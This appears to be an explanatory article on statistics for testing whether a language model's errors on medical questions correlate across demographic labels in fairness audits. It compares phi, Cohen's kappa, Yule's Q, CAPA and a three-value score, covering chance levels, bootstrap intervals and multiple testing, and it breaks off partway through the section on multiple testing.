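# Correlation of a Model's Errors Across Demographic Groups as a Test for Shared or Compounded Inequity

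## What does it mean for a model's errors to be correlated across groups?

Auditors often test language models by asking the same question several times and changing only the demographic group it mentions. Most of these audits compare how often the model fails for each group, and a few also compare which questions it fails. If a model tends to get the same medical questions wrong when the patient is Black as when the patient is poor, its errors are positively correlated across those two groups. Some researchers take a positive correlation as a sign that the groups share an inequity, or that their inequities compound, and a negative correlation as a sign that the model treats the groups differently.

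### One question, three versions

*Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 55-year-old patient who arrives at the emergency room with acute chest pain. An auditor can ask a model which diagnostic test the doctor should order, then repeat the question about "a 55-year-old Black patient" and again about "a 55-year-old low-income patient". The right answer is an electrocardiogram in all three cases. If the model gives that answer for the first two but recommends a chest X-ray for the low-income patient, the auditor marks the first two answers right and the third wrong.

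The chest-pain question is one *item*, and "Black" and "low-income" are *labels*. An item with a label added is a *labelled version*, and the item with no label is the *base version*. The *ground truth* is the answer that an exam board or a panel of clinicians has fixed as correct. After a few hundred items, the auditor has a column of right and wrong answers for each label, with the items in the same order in every column. The *error rate* under a label is the share of wrong answers in its column.

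In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested nine models this way on 2,364 questions from the American medical licensing exam. Near the end of each case they inserted one sentence about the patient, such as that the patient identifies as homosexual or is Catholic, and they counted any answer that did not match the exam's as wrong. GPT-5.1 got 10.8% of the base versions wrong and 12.1% of the versions with a homosexual patient. For OpenBioLLM-70B, a model built for medicine, the error rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. A smaller medical model correctly diagnosed osteoarthritis in one base version but switched to gout when the sentence about homosexuality was added. Other teams have used many more labels. In a 2025 study described in UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied details such as the patient's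 race, income and housing.

All of this assumes that the demographic label doesn't change the correct answer, but sometimes it does. In another example from Ji and colleagues, a model is asked which drug to prescribe for a 60-year-old with severe hypertension, and then asked the same about a Black patient. The main American guideline of 2017 recommended a narrower choice of first drugs for most Black adults, so a model that changes its answer may be following the guideline. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sorts its 1,636 race pairs and 946 gender pairs by whether the response should stay the same or take the demographic detail into account. An auditor who wants to count errors against a single correct answer needs pairs where the response should stay the same.

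Some audits also don't use ground truth. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, asked ten open models to rate the urgency of children's emergency cases on the five-level scale that American hospitals use. They compared each model's answer to a labelled case with its answer to the base version. This measures change, which is not always error, because the label may have corrected a wrong base answer.

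An older kind of audit looks at real patients. Aljohani and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program for allocating extra care. The program used past healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less had been spent on Black patients, the program gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were no sicker. An audit like this can find a serious bias, but it cannot yield an item-level correlation, because no patient appears in the data once as Black and once as white, so the two groups' results have no natural pairing. Matching similar patients across the groups would create approximate pairs, but the correlation would then depend on how good the matching was.

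The labelled-version design removes differences in how sick the two groups are, since each item serves as its own control. But a real low-income patient's record may differ from a richer patient's in dozens of ways, and inserting one word into an item reproduces none of these differences.

### Why the error rate is not enough

Imagine two models that each answer the same ten questions under two labels. A cross marks a wrong answer.

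| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, "Black" | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model A, "low-income" | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model B, "Black" | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model B, "low-income" | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

Every row has an error rate of 20%, so an auditor who reports only error rates would describe the two models identically. But Model A fails questions 3 and 7 under both labels, which makes them *joint errors*. Model B has no joint errors. It has four *discordant items*, questions that it gets right under one label and wrong under the other. Changing the patient from Black to low-income therefore changes Model B's results on four of the ten questions, even though neither group does worse on average. The same change has no effect on Model A's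 results.

Ties like this occur in real audits. Testoni and Calixto report that Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 0.97 percentage points both when the patient was homosexual and when the patient was Catholic. Its error rate was therefore about 27.6% under each label, or some 650 questions. The percentages would be the same whether the model missed the same 650 questions under both labels or two sets with no question in common. Ji and colleagues report that GPT-4 had an error rate of 18.0% on medical questions about Hispanic patients and the same rate on those about Native American patients. From these figures alone, the share of items GPT-4 got wrong for both groups could be anywhere from 0% to 18%. As that share rises, the share it got wrong for only one group falls from 36% to 0%.

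Breaking the changes down by direction can narrow the range. Aljohani and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained further on triage cases, using 352 children's cases. Adding that the child had a safe home and adding that there were concerns about safety at home each changed 15 of the model's answers (4.26%). But the mention of a safe home made 12 cases less urgent and 3 more urgent, whereas the mention of safety concerns made 2 less urgent and 13 more urgent. So although the two labels changed answers at the same rate, at most five cases can have moved in the same direction under both. This need not be bias, since, as the researchers say, worry about a child's home may be a legitimate reason for urgency.

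### Three other correlations

Researchers use much the same vocabulary for other things, and it is easy to carry a result from one to another by mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models to see whether they fail together. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. This study compares different models on the same question, whereas an audit across groups keeps the model fixed and changes the group label. A high rate of agreement between models is a reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether either model treats Black and low-income patients alike. *Bias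 Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) has the same limit because it compares the biases of 30 models with one another.

People also say that errors "correlate with race" when they mean that the model fails more often for one race than for another. This is a relation between group membership and error, and auditors usually express it as a gap in error rates. *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) uses a standard measure of this type for programs that flag toxic comments. It takes the rate at which the program wrongly flags harmless comments about each group, finds how far each rate is from the overall rate, and adds up the distances. It does the same for toxic comments that the program misses. A program with equal rates for every group scores zero. Model A and Model B in the table both score zero because every row has the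 same error rate, so a measure of this type cannot distinguish them.

Economists who study admissions and hiring instead use correlation to mean agreement between deciders about the same group of people. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, model several colleges that rank the same applicants and whose rankings agree more closely for one group than for another. Suppose two colleges each reject half of a group. A quarter of the group is rejected by both if the colleges' judgments are unrelated, and half if they are identical. In the fuller model, where admission cutoffs adjust, members of the group with the higher correlation are still more likely to get no place, and this can happen even when each college's ranking, taken alone, is fair to both groups. Correlation can therefore itself be a source of harm in this setting, but the setting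 differs from an item-level audit, which has a single decider and at least two labels.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that biases against different groups might be correlated is much older than language models. In 1946 the psychologist Eugene Hartley reported an experiment in which participants rated how much social distance they wanted from 39 real groups, most of them ethnic, and three invented ones, such as the "Pireneans". According to the handbook chapter *Generalized Prejudice* (2016), many of the ratings correlated substantially, including those of the invented groups. Participants could not have had bad experiences with groups that don't exist, so the correlation presumably came from the participants themselves. By 1954 Gordon Allport, whose book *The Nature of Prejudice* shaped the field, was calling this spread of prejudice across groups "one of the facts of which we are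 most certain".

*Generalized Prejudice* reports that a single underlying factor, which psychologists now call generalized prejudice, accounts for more than half of the differences between individuals in how far they devalue immigrants, women, gay people, and old, overweight or disabled people. This result depends on which groups are included, though, and researchers in this tradition have mostly asked about disadvantaged ones, as Brandt and Crawford (2019) point out in *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice*. When Robin Bergh and Mark Brandt asked Americans about roughly 40 groups of all kinds, they found three clusters, according to Bergh's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology: marginalized groups, privileged and conservative groups, and groups with unconventional values. In the last cluster, people who feel warmly towards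 atheists tend to be cooler towards Christians. A rival school holds that prejudices are specific to each group and to the circumstances in which people meet it. *Walloons as General or Specific Others?* contrasts this view with the generalized one.

Cheng and colleagues brought the idea into language technology in 2022. They cited the psychological findings as a reason to expect a program's biases on gender, race and religion to be related, and tested how reducing one bias affects another. In 2024, Ji and colleagues made the comparison at the level of single questions, using a score for whether a model gives the same wrong answer under two labels. Aljohani and colleagues applied that score to emergency triage in 2026.

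Hartley found a correlation across people, in which those who are cold towards one group tend to be cold towards another. The closest counterpart in AI would be to measure how biased many models are against two groups and test whether the models that are more biased against one are also more biased against the other. An item-level correlation is calculated across questions for a single model. It also compares mistakes rather than attitudes, and a wrong answer about chest pain may have nothing to do with what the model has learned about any group. Even if generalized prejudice is as strong as Allport believed, it gives no direct reason to expect one model to fail the same questions for Black patients as for poor ones.

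## How is the correlation computed from right and wrong answers?

With a column of right and wrong answers for each of two labels, an auditor can sort every item into one of four cells. The model gets it right under both labels, wrong under both, wrong under the first only, or wrong under the second only. Suppose an auditor puts 100 multiple-choice questions to a model, once about a Black patient and once about a low-income patient, and counts the results:

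| | Right, "low-income" | Wrong, "low-income" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, "Black" | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong, "Black" | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The error rate is 20% under each label. There are 12 joint errors and 16 discordant items, 8 in each direction.

Engineers who combine several models have long used the same table to find models that fail on different questions. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, notes that several of their standard measures are computed from these four counts. The measures can still differ widely for the same table, and the score that Ji and colleagues introduced for audits across groups can even have the opposite sign.

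Before counting right and wrong answers, the auditor has to decide how to treat refusals and responses with no recognizable option. Donghwan Kim kept only the questions on which every model gave a valid answer, which left 453 of 500 on one benchmark. That is reasonable for comparing models, but in an audit across groups it could hide a higher refusal rate for one label, because the refused questions would be dropped from the table.

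### The three-value score

Ji and colleagues give each item one of three values for each pair of labels:

- +1 if the model gives the same wrong answer under both labels
- −1 if it is right under one label and wrong under the other
- 0 if it is right under both

They call the result a correlation, but they don't specify what value an item gets when the model gives two different wrong answers, or how they combine the values of single items into one number for a pair of labels.

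The simplest guess is that the correlation is an average over all items. If all 12 joint errors in the example are identical, the total is 12 − 16 = −4, and the average is −0.04. If the model gave different wrong answers on three of the 12, the average would be −0.07 when those three count as 0, or −0.10 when they count as −1.

One published result is hard to reconcile with this guess. On medical questions, Ji and colleagues report a value above 0.17 for the labels "unemployed" and "disabled". GPT-4's error rates under those labels were 18.5% and 32.2%. Even if GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer for the disabled patient on every question it missed for the unemployed one, 18.5% of the questions would be joint errors and 13.7% would be discordant, so the average could not exceed 0.05. The maximum is about the same or lower for the other models whose error rates they tabulate. The reported value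 may come from Gemini or Claude, which they also tested, or they may have combined the items differently.

### Phi

The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns, with each wrong answer written as 1 and each right answer as 0. Its numerator is the covariance, which is the share of joint errors minus the product of the two error rates. Here the covariance is 0.12 − (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.08. Dividing it by the product of the columns' standard deviations, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, gives a phi of 0.50.

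*A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) gives the equivalent formula in terms of counts:

phi = (both right × both wrong − only first wrong × only second wrong) ÷ √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

In the example, this is (72 × 12 − 8 × 8) ÷ √(80 × 20 × 80 × 20), or 800 ÷ 1,600, which is again 0.50.

When the model's error rate is the same for both patients, as it is here, phi equals the difference between two percentages. Of the 20 questions the model missed for the Black patient, it also missed 12 (60%) for the low-income patient. Of the 80 it got right for the Black patient, it missed 8 (10%) for the low-income patient. The difference is 50 percentage points, or a phi of 0.5.

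### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) devised *error consistency* in *Beyond accuracy* to test whether image-recognition networks and people use the same strategy. They reasoned that two deciders can make the same number of mistakes in different ways, but should get the same pictures wrong if they share a strategy. In one experiment, ten people and a set of networks sorted the same 1,280 pictures, each of which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people and only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system.

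The calculation starts with observed agreement, which is the share of items that are right under both labels or wrong under both. In the example it is 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84. Expected agreement is what the two error rates would produce if the errors had nothing to do with each other: 0.80 × 0.80 for shared right answers plus 0.20 × 0.20 for shared errors, or 0.68. Error consistency is the excess divided by the largest excess possible:

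kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

This is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between raters. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether each answer was right, ignoring which of the 16 categories the person or network had chosen. Although they call the measure "error consistency", shared right answers and shared errors both count as agreement. They concede that the term may sound imprecise, but defend it on the ground that the few errors carry most of the information when accuracy is high.

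*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a concrete interpretation. If we fill in the second column by copying the first column's result on randomly chosen items and drawing the rest at random with the same error rate, kappa equals the share of copied items. With half the items copied, 10 of the first column's 20 errors are copied and two of the other 10 are matched by chance, which gives the 12 joint errors in the example. The model doesn't actually copy results. If the error rates differ, kappa equals the copied share only when the first column has as many wrong answers as right ones.

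Geirhos and colleagues left Pearson's correlation out of their comparison because earlier work had found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. They cite one article on dental examiners and another from a journal of animal reproduction. The usual objection is that two sets of scores can correlate perfectly without ever agreeing, as when one dentist always counts two more cavities than another. This objection is weak for right and wrong answers, because phi can reach 1 only if the two columns are identical.

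The remaining difference between phi and kappa comes from unequal error rates. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another comparison of vision models with people, shows that kappa is twice the covariance divided by 1 minus expected agreement. Kappa therefore equals phi when the error rates are equal and is closer to zero than phi when they differ. In most audits the gap is negligible. With the error rates of 22.6% and 29.8% that Testoni and Calixto found for OpenBioLLM-70B, kappa would be about 2% smaller than phi.

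### Yule's Q

The statistician Udny Yule's measure compares odds. When the model has missed a question for the Black patient, the odds that it also misses it for the low-income patient are 12 to 8, or 1.5. When it has got the question right for the Black patient, they are 8 to 72, or about 0.11. The first odds are 13.5 times the second. *Yule's Q* puts this ratio on a scale from −1 to 1:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only first wrong × only second wrong) ÷ (both right × both wrong + only first wrong × only second wrong)

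For the example, Q = (864 − 64) ÷ (864 + 64), which is about 0.86. *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) lists Q beside phi as a way to compare two classifiers. A Q of 0.86 looks much stronger than a phi of 0.50, but both come from the same answers, so an auditor can't compare a Q from one study with a phi from another. Q also reaches 1 whenever either discordant cell is empty, no matter how many answers are in the other. If a model missed 10 questions for the Black patient and the same 10 plus 20 more for the low-income patient, Q would be 1, phi 0.51 and kappa 0.41.

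### Why the three-value score is negative

Phi, kappa and Q all contain the same difference, the "both right" count times the "both wrong" count, minus the product of the two discordant counts. They therefore have the same sign, which is positive whenever the joint error rate is higher than the product of the two separate error rates. In the example, the joint error rate is three times that product.

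The three-value score, by contrast, is positive only if identical joint errors outnumber discordant items, and here there are 12 against 16. It counts the 72 questions that the model got right under both labels as zero. Those questions strongly affect phi and kappa, because when errors are this rare, 12 joint errors are more than chance would predict.

An identity that Donghwan Kim uses shows how the error rate affects the score. The average of the two error rates always equals the share of joint errors plus half the share of discordant items (0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20). If all joint errors are identical, the averaged score is therefore

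three times the share of joint errors − twice the average error rate = 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04

The score is positive only if the share of joint errors exceeds two-thirds of the average error rate. In the example, the share is 60% of that rate, slightly too low for a positive score.

The sign of the three-value score can also change while phi stays the same. Take a weaker model with an error rate of 40% under each label: 48 questions right under both, 28 wrong under both, and 12 wrong under each label alone. Phi is 0.50 again, but the three-value score is now +0.04. Conversely, consider a model that makes two errors under each label, never on the same question, and gets the other 96 right under both. Its score is −0.04, as in the original example, but its phi is −0.02 instead of 0.50. An auditor who reads −0.04 as a sign that the model treats two groups differently could be looking at either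 the original model or this one.

### When both answers are wrong, are they the same?

Unlike phi, kappa and Q, Ji and colleagues' score takes account of *which* wrong answer the model gives. If a model wrongly answers the earlier chest-pain question with an X-ray for the low-income patient and antacids for the Black patient, phi counts the two errors as agreement, even though the difference could be serious for the patients.

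Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to error consistency in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They give the extreme case of two models that are always wrong in different ways, which they say would score a perfect 1. The formula is actually undefined in that case, because it divides zero by zero. But two models that missed the same 99 questions out of 100, and never chose the same wrong option, would score 1.

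In their comparison of more than 350 models, Kim and colleagues measure this directly with *same-wrong-answer agreement*, the share of joint errors on which the two wrong answers match. If the model in the example chose the same wrong option on 9 of its 12 joint errors, the value is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. The measure leaves out shared right answers because Kim and colleagues wanted to know how similar the mistakes were, and two accurate models will agree on many questions simply by being right.

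The agreement rate depends on how many wrong options each question has. On a leaderboard where most questions had ten options, models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 60% on the four-option leaderboard. But random choice among the wrong options would have produced only 12.7% agreement on the first leaderboard, compared with a third on the second. For open-ended answers, the auditor also needs a rule for when two wrong answers count as the same.

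Same-wrong-answer agreement has a blind spot of its own, since it ignores discordant items. It would still be 0.75 if the model had 60 discordant items and not 16. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, get around this by starting from every question that at least one of two models misses. In the example there are 28 such questions, and the same wrong answer appears under both labels on 9 of them, or 32%. This figure is the product of two others:

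- the chance that both answers are wrong, given that at least one is: 12 ÷ 28 = 0.43
- the chance that they match, given that both are wrong: 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

The split helps auditors distinguish a model that fails on different questions for the two groups from one that fails on the same questions but makes different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues modified kappa itself. Their measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when both models choose the same option. It also lowers expected agreement by assuming that unrelated errors spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options per question, observed agreement in the example is 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81, and expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 0.65. CAPA is then about 0.45, compared with 0.54 if all 12 joint errors had matched. With only two options, two wrong answers always match, so CAPA reduces to error consistency. The full version uses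 the probability that each model assigns to every option, so that a model split 51 to 49 between two answers doesn't count as completely different from one split 49 to 51.

### From two models to two labels

Phi and Yule's Q can relate any two yes-or-no variables, but researchers designed error consistency, same-wrong-answer agreement and CAPA to compare two separate deciders. These measures work equally well for one model under two labels, because they require only two lists of answers to the same items in the same order. In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used CAPA in a similar way. They put the same questions to eight models in 20 languages and compared each model's answers between languages. A model was usually more similar to itself across languages than to other models in the same language. An audit across groups would compare a model's answers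 under two labels instead of in two languages.

That result also shows that what counts as high agreement depends on what is being compared. Two labelled versions of a question differ by a few words and go to the same model, so their answers should match far more often than the answers of two different models. A same-wrong-answer agreement of 60% is striking between models from different companies, but between the "Black" and "low-income" versions of a question it could mean that the label changes the model's mistakes quite often.

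Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Tieman and Markou put each question to each model five times and compared every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which makes 25 pairings per question. An auditor can compare a single model's answers under two demographic labels in the same way. If the model is wrong in two of five runs for the Black patient and three of five for the low-income patient, 6 of the 25 pairings are wrong under both labels, 6 are right under both and 13 are wrong under only one. The auditor then adds up the pairings over all questions to fill the four cells, and doesn't have to score each question as simply right or wrong.

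Some tasks have no single right option, such as rating how well a résumé fits a job description. Kim and colleagues had 20 models do this, subtracted a human's rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. An auditor could do the same with ratings of a case's urgency, using a panel of clinicians for the reference ratings. Two ratings that are both one level too low would then count as more alike than two that miss in opposite directions.

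### What each measure keeps and discards

The values below are for the example, with nine of the 12 joint errors identical except where the table states otherwise.

| Measure | Value | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-value score, averaged | −0.04 if all 12 match | Identical joint errors and discordant items | How rare errors are; it has no rule for different wrong answers |
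| Phi | 0.50 | All four counts | Which wrong answer the model gave |
| Error consistency | 0.50 | All four counts | Which wrong answer the model gave |
| Yule's Q | 0.86 | The ratio of the odds | Which wrong answer the model gave, and the error rates |
| CAPA | 0.45 | All four counts and whether wrong answers match | Which wrong option the two answers share |
| Same-wrong-answer agreement | 0.75 | Whether wrong answers match | Discordant items and shared right answers |

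None of these measures accounts for how bad a mistake is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measure and CAPA, noting that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others. In medicine, an unnecessary blood test and a missed heart attack would count the same.

The measures also ignore which patient each discordant item went against, and this omission matters more in a fairness audit. Suppose all 16 discordant items in the example had gone against the low-income patient, with the joint errors unchanged. The error rates would then be 12% for the Black patient and 28% for the low-income one. The three-value score would stay at −0.04, while phi would rise from 0.50 to 0.59, kappa from 0.50 to 0.52 and Q from 0.86 to 1. By these last three measures, the two groups' errors would look more alike, even though one group now fares much worse. An auditor can avoid this problem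 by publishing the four counts, the number of matching wrong answers and the number of options for each question. Readers can then work out both error rates and every value in the table.

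## What value would unrelated errors give?

Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 questions about a Black patient and 20 of the same 100 about a low-income patient, and the errors are unrelated. About a fifth of the questions it misses for one patient will also be ones it misses for the other. An auditor should therefore expect 4 joint errors, 32 discordant items (wrong for only one patient) and 64 questions right for both. Phi, kappa and Yule's Q are all zero for these counts, but the three-value score is (4 − 32) ÷ 100, or −0.28.

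### The chance level of the three-value score

The same calculation works for any pair of error rates, as long as the score is an average over items. Let *a* and *b* be the two error rates, *w* the share of items that are joint errors, and *q* the share of joint errors on which the two wrong answers match. Matching joint errors add *qw* to the score. Items missed only under the first label subtract *a* − *w*, and items missed only under the second subtract *b* − *w*. So

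score = qw − (a − w) − (b − w) = (2 + q)w − a − b

If the errors are unrelated, *w* is *a* × *b*. With both error rates at 0.2 and every joint error identical (*q* = 1), the score is 3 × 0.04 − 0.4 = −0.28, as above. At these error rates, the score can range from −0.4, when the model misses no question under both labels, to 0.2, when it misses the same 20 questions under both.

A score of zero needs a joint-error share of 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 13%, which is more than three times what chance would produce. Phi is then about 0.58, so zero does not mean "unrelated" on this scale. At these error rates the two measures have a simple relation:

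score = −0.28 + 0.48 × phi

The original example, with 12 joint errors and a phi of 0.50, has a value of −0.04. This is 0.24 above the chance level, although it looks like a very weak negative correlation.

The chance level also moves with the error rate. The table assumes equal error rates and identical joint errors.

| Error rate under each label | Lowest possible score | Chance level | Highest possible score | Phi at a score of zero |
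|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | −0.20 | −0.17 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 20% | −0.40 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 40% | −0.80 | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Unrelated errors give a negative score whenever the model misses fewer than two-thirds of the questions. An auditor who ranks pairs of labels by this score is partly ranking them by how often the model fails. For example, a score of −0.20 is above chance if the error rates are 20%, but it is the lowest possible score if they are 10%.

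*q* has little effect on the chance level, because joint errors are rare when errors are unrelated. If the model picked at random among three wrong options, *q* would be a third and the chance level would fall only from −0.28 to −0.31. *q* has more effect on the highest possible score, which is 0.2 × *q*. In an audit, *q* is probably high, because the same model answers both versions. Kim and colleagues found that even two separate but related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of their joint errors. It is still better to report *q* separately, as *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) does when it compares the errors of different models.

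Ji and colleagues found that "low-income" had negative values with every other label on medical questions, and suggested that the model treats low income as a distinct factor. If their score is an item average, unrelated errors and even errors with a fairly strong positive correlation would also produce negative values. A different denominator wouldn't change the sign. If the auditor divided by the number of items missed under at least one label, unrelated errors in the example would score −28 ÷ 36, or −0.78.

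### Limits on phi and kappa

When errors are unrelated, phi and kappa both have an expected value of zero, whatever the error rates. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) show in *Measuring Dependence between Events* that phi is zero only when two events are independent, regardless of how often each occurs. But the error rates limit the range of both measures, so neither can always reach 1 or −1.

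In the earlier case, a model misses 10 of 100 questions for the Black patient, and the same 10 plus 20 more for the low-income patient. The overlap is as large as it can be, but phi is only 0.51 and kappa only 0.41. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the observed agreement used to calculate kappa can be at most 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. With accuracies of 90% and 70%, agreement can't exceed 80%. Unrelated errors would produce 66% agreement, so the highest possible kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.41.

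Klein and colleagues show that this limit has affected published comparisons. They reexamined a 2021 benchmark that compared 52 image-recognition networks with people, and found many conditions in which accuracies differed so much that kappa had to be low. In those conditions, a low kappa was not evidence that the networks and the people failed on different pictures.

Unequal error rates also make it harder to read kappa as the share of results that were copied. Klein and colleagues show that kappa is then the copied share multiplied by a mismatch factor, which depends on which column is the original. For error rates of 10% and 30%, a kappa of 0.3 corresponds to copying 57% of the results if the more accurate column is the original, and 24% if the less accurate one is. This is a minor problem in most audits, because adding a label usually changes the error rate by only a few points. With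 rates of 20% and 22%, the factor is within 4% of 1 whichever column is the original.

When the error rates are equal, the correlation can reach 1, but it can reach −1 only if the model misses exactly half of the questions. Klein and colleagues' statement that every value from −1 to 1 is possible is true only in that case. At an error rate of 20%, the lowest possible phi or kappa is −0.25, which occurs when the model misses no question under both labels. The minimum is −0.11 at 10% and −0.05 at 5%. An accurate model therefore can't produce a strongly negative correlation, which limits an auditor who wants to use negative correlations as a sign of different treatment. A short test also could not reliably detect a weakly negative one, because with 100 questions and 10 unrelated errors under each label, there is a one-in-three chance that no question is missed under both.

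### Should an auditor correct for the limits?

Pohle and colleagues argue that phi is the wrong measure of dependence because of these limits. Their example is the smallpox epidemic of 1892–93 in Leicester, where 2 of the 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of the 158 unvaccinated. Phi for vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, which suggests a weak relation, but so many patients recovered that phi could not have exceeded 0.28.

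They recommend either Yule's Q or a little-known measure that the ecologist LaMont Cole proposed in 1949. *Cole's coefficient* divides the covariance by the highest covariance that the two rates allow if the correlation is positive, and by the absolute value of the lowest if it is negative. The coefficient is 0.83 for the smallpox data and 0.50 for the audit with 12 joint errors, where it equals phi because the two error rates are equal.

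The three-value score can also be converted to Cole's coefficient if all joint errors are identical and the score is above chance. The auditor subtracts the chance level from the score, then divides by the distance from the chance level to the highest possible score. In the example, this gives (−0.04 + 0.28) ÷ (0.20 + 0.28) = 0.50.

In a fairness audit, though, the correction can mislead. When the model misses the same 10 questions for both patients and 20 more for the low-income patient, Cole's coefficient is 1. That describes the overlap fairly, but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats the two patients alike. Pohle and colleagues point out that phi measures how close two events are to being identical, which may be exactly what an auditor wants to know. Phi is safer if only one number will be reported, but Cole's coefficient is more informative when both error rates appear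 beside it.

### How many items are enough?

Even if a model's errors are unrelated, phi will rarely be exactly zero on a finite set of questions. With 100 questions, phi will usually fall between about −0.2 and 0.2, and the three-value score for error rates of 20% between about −0.38 and −0.18.

Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. The auditor draws 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps each item's results under both labels. The auditor recalculates kappa for the new set, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. One reason to prefer simulation here, according to Geirhos and colleagues, is that the confidence interval Cohen originally published for kappa was wrong, and many studies still use it.

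The intervals are wide. For the example with a phi of 0.50, the standard large-sample formula gives a range of about 0.29 to 0.71. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that intervals still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark. They also added intervals to Brain-Score, which ranks vision models by their resemblance to the brain, and found that any of the top ten models could have been second-best by this measure.

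Asking the same question several times doesn't solve this problem. If an auditor runs each of 100 questions five times under each of two labels, there are 2,500 pairings of answers but still only 100 questions. Treating the pairings as independent could make the interval up to five times too narrow. The bootstrap should draw whole questions, with all of their runs, and use the same questions for every label. The auditor can then calculate the difference in phi between two pairs of labels in each sample.

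### When the model makes few mistakes

The precision of a phi estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of questions. To get an interval about 0.2 wide around a phi of 0.5, an auditor would need roughly 450 questions at an error rate of 20%, 1,500 at 5% and 7,300 at 1%. In each case the model makes between about 70 and 90 errors under each label.

This becomes a serious problem as models approach full marks on a test. GPT-5.1 got 10.8% of the 2,364 exam questions used by Testoni and Calixto wrong, which is about 255 errors. A model with an error rate of 1% would make about 24, and the interval around a phi of 0.5 would be about 0.35 wide. If a model makes no errors under one label, phi is undefined because the column for that label has no variation, as *smartcor* (2026) notes. Kappa is then zero, however badly the model does under the other label, and an auditor could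 easily mistake this for evidence that the errors are unrelated.

The bootstrap also becomes biased when accuracy is close to 100%. If a model makes two errors in 100 questions under one label, about 13% of bootstrap samples will contain neither error, and kappa will be zero in those samples. Klein and colleagues found that this makes the bootstrapped values fall below the true one. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against accuracy above 90%.

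Cole's coefficient and Yule's Q are even less reliable with so few errors. If the model makes two errors under each label and the errors are unrelated across labels, it has a 96% chance of making no joint errors. Both measures would then be −1, which looks like a perfect negative relation.

The best remedy is a harder test. Dropping the questions that the model gets right under both labels instead would make phi negative or zero in every audit, even though those questions seem to contain no information about the model's errors. In the example, it would leave 12 joint errors and 16 discordant items, and phi would fall from 0.50 to −0.40.

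### Testing 190 pairs at once

The result tables of Ji and colleagues cover 20 labels, which form 190 pairs. If an auditor tested each pair at the usual 5% threshold and all the errors were unrelated, an average of nine or ten pairs would appear significant. A heatmap of 190 values makes this worse, because readers tend to look at the darkest cells. The highest value is probably partly due to chance, and the same pair will tend to have a lower value on a new set of questions.

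*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes methods that limit the *familywise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the corrected threshold would be 0.05 ÷ 190, or about 0.00026.

An alternative is to shuffle the results and see how high the largest phi gets by luck. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024) calls this *max correction*. For an audit with 20 labels, it would work as follows:

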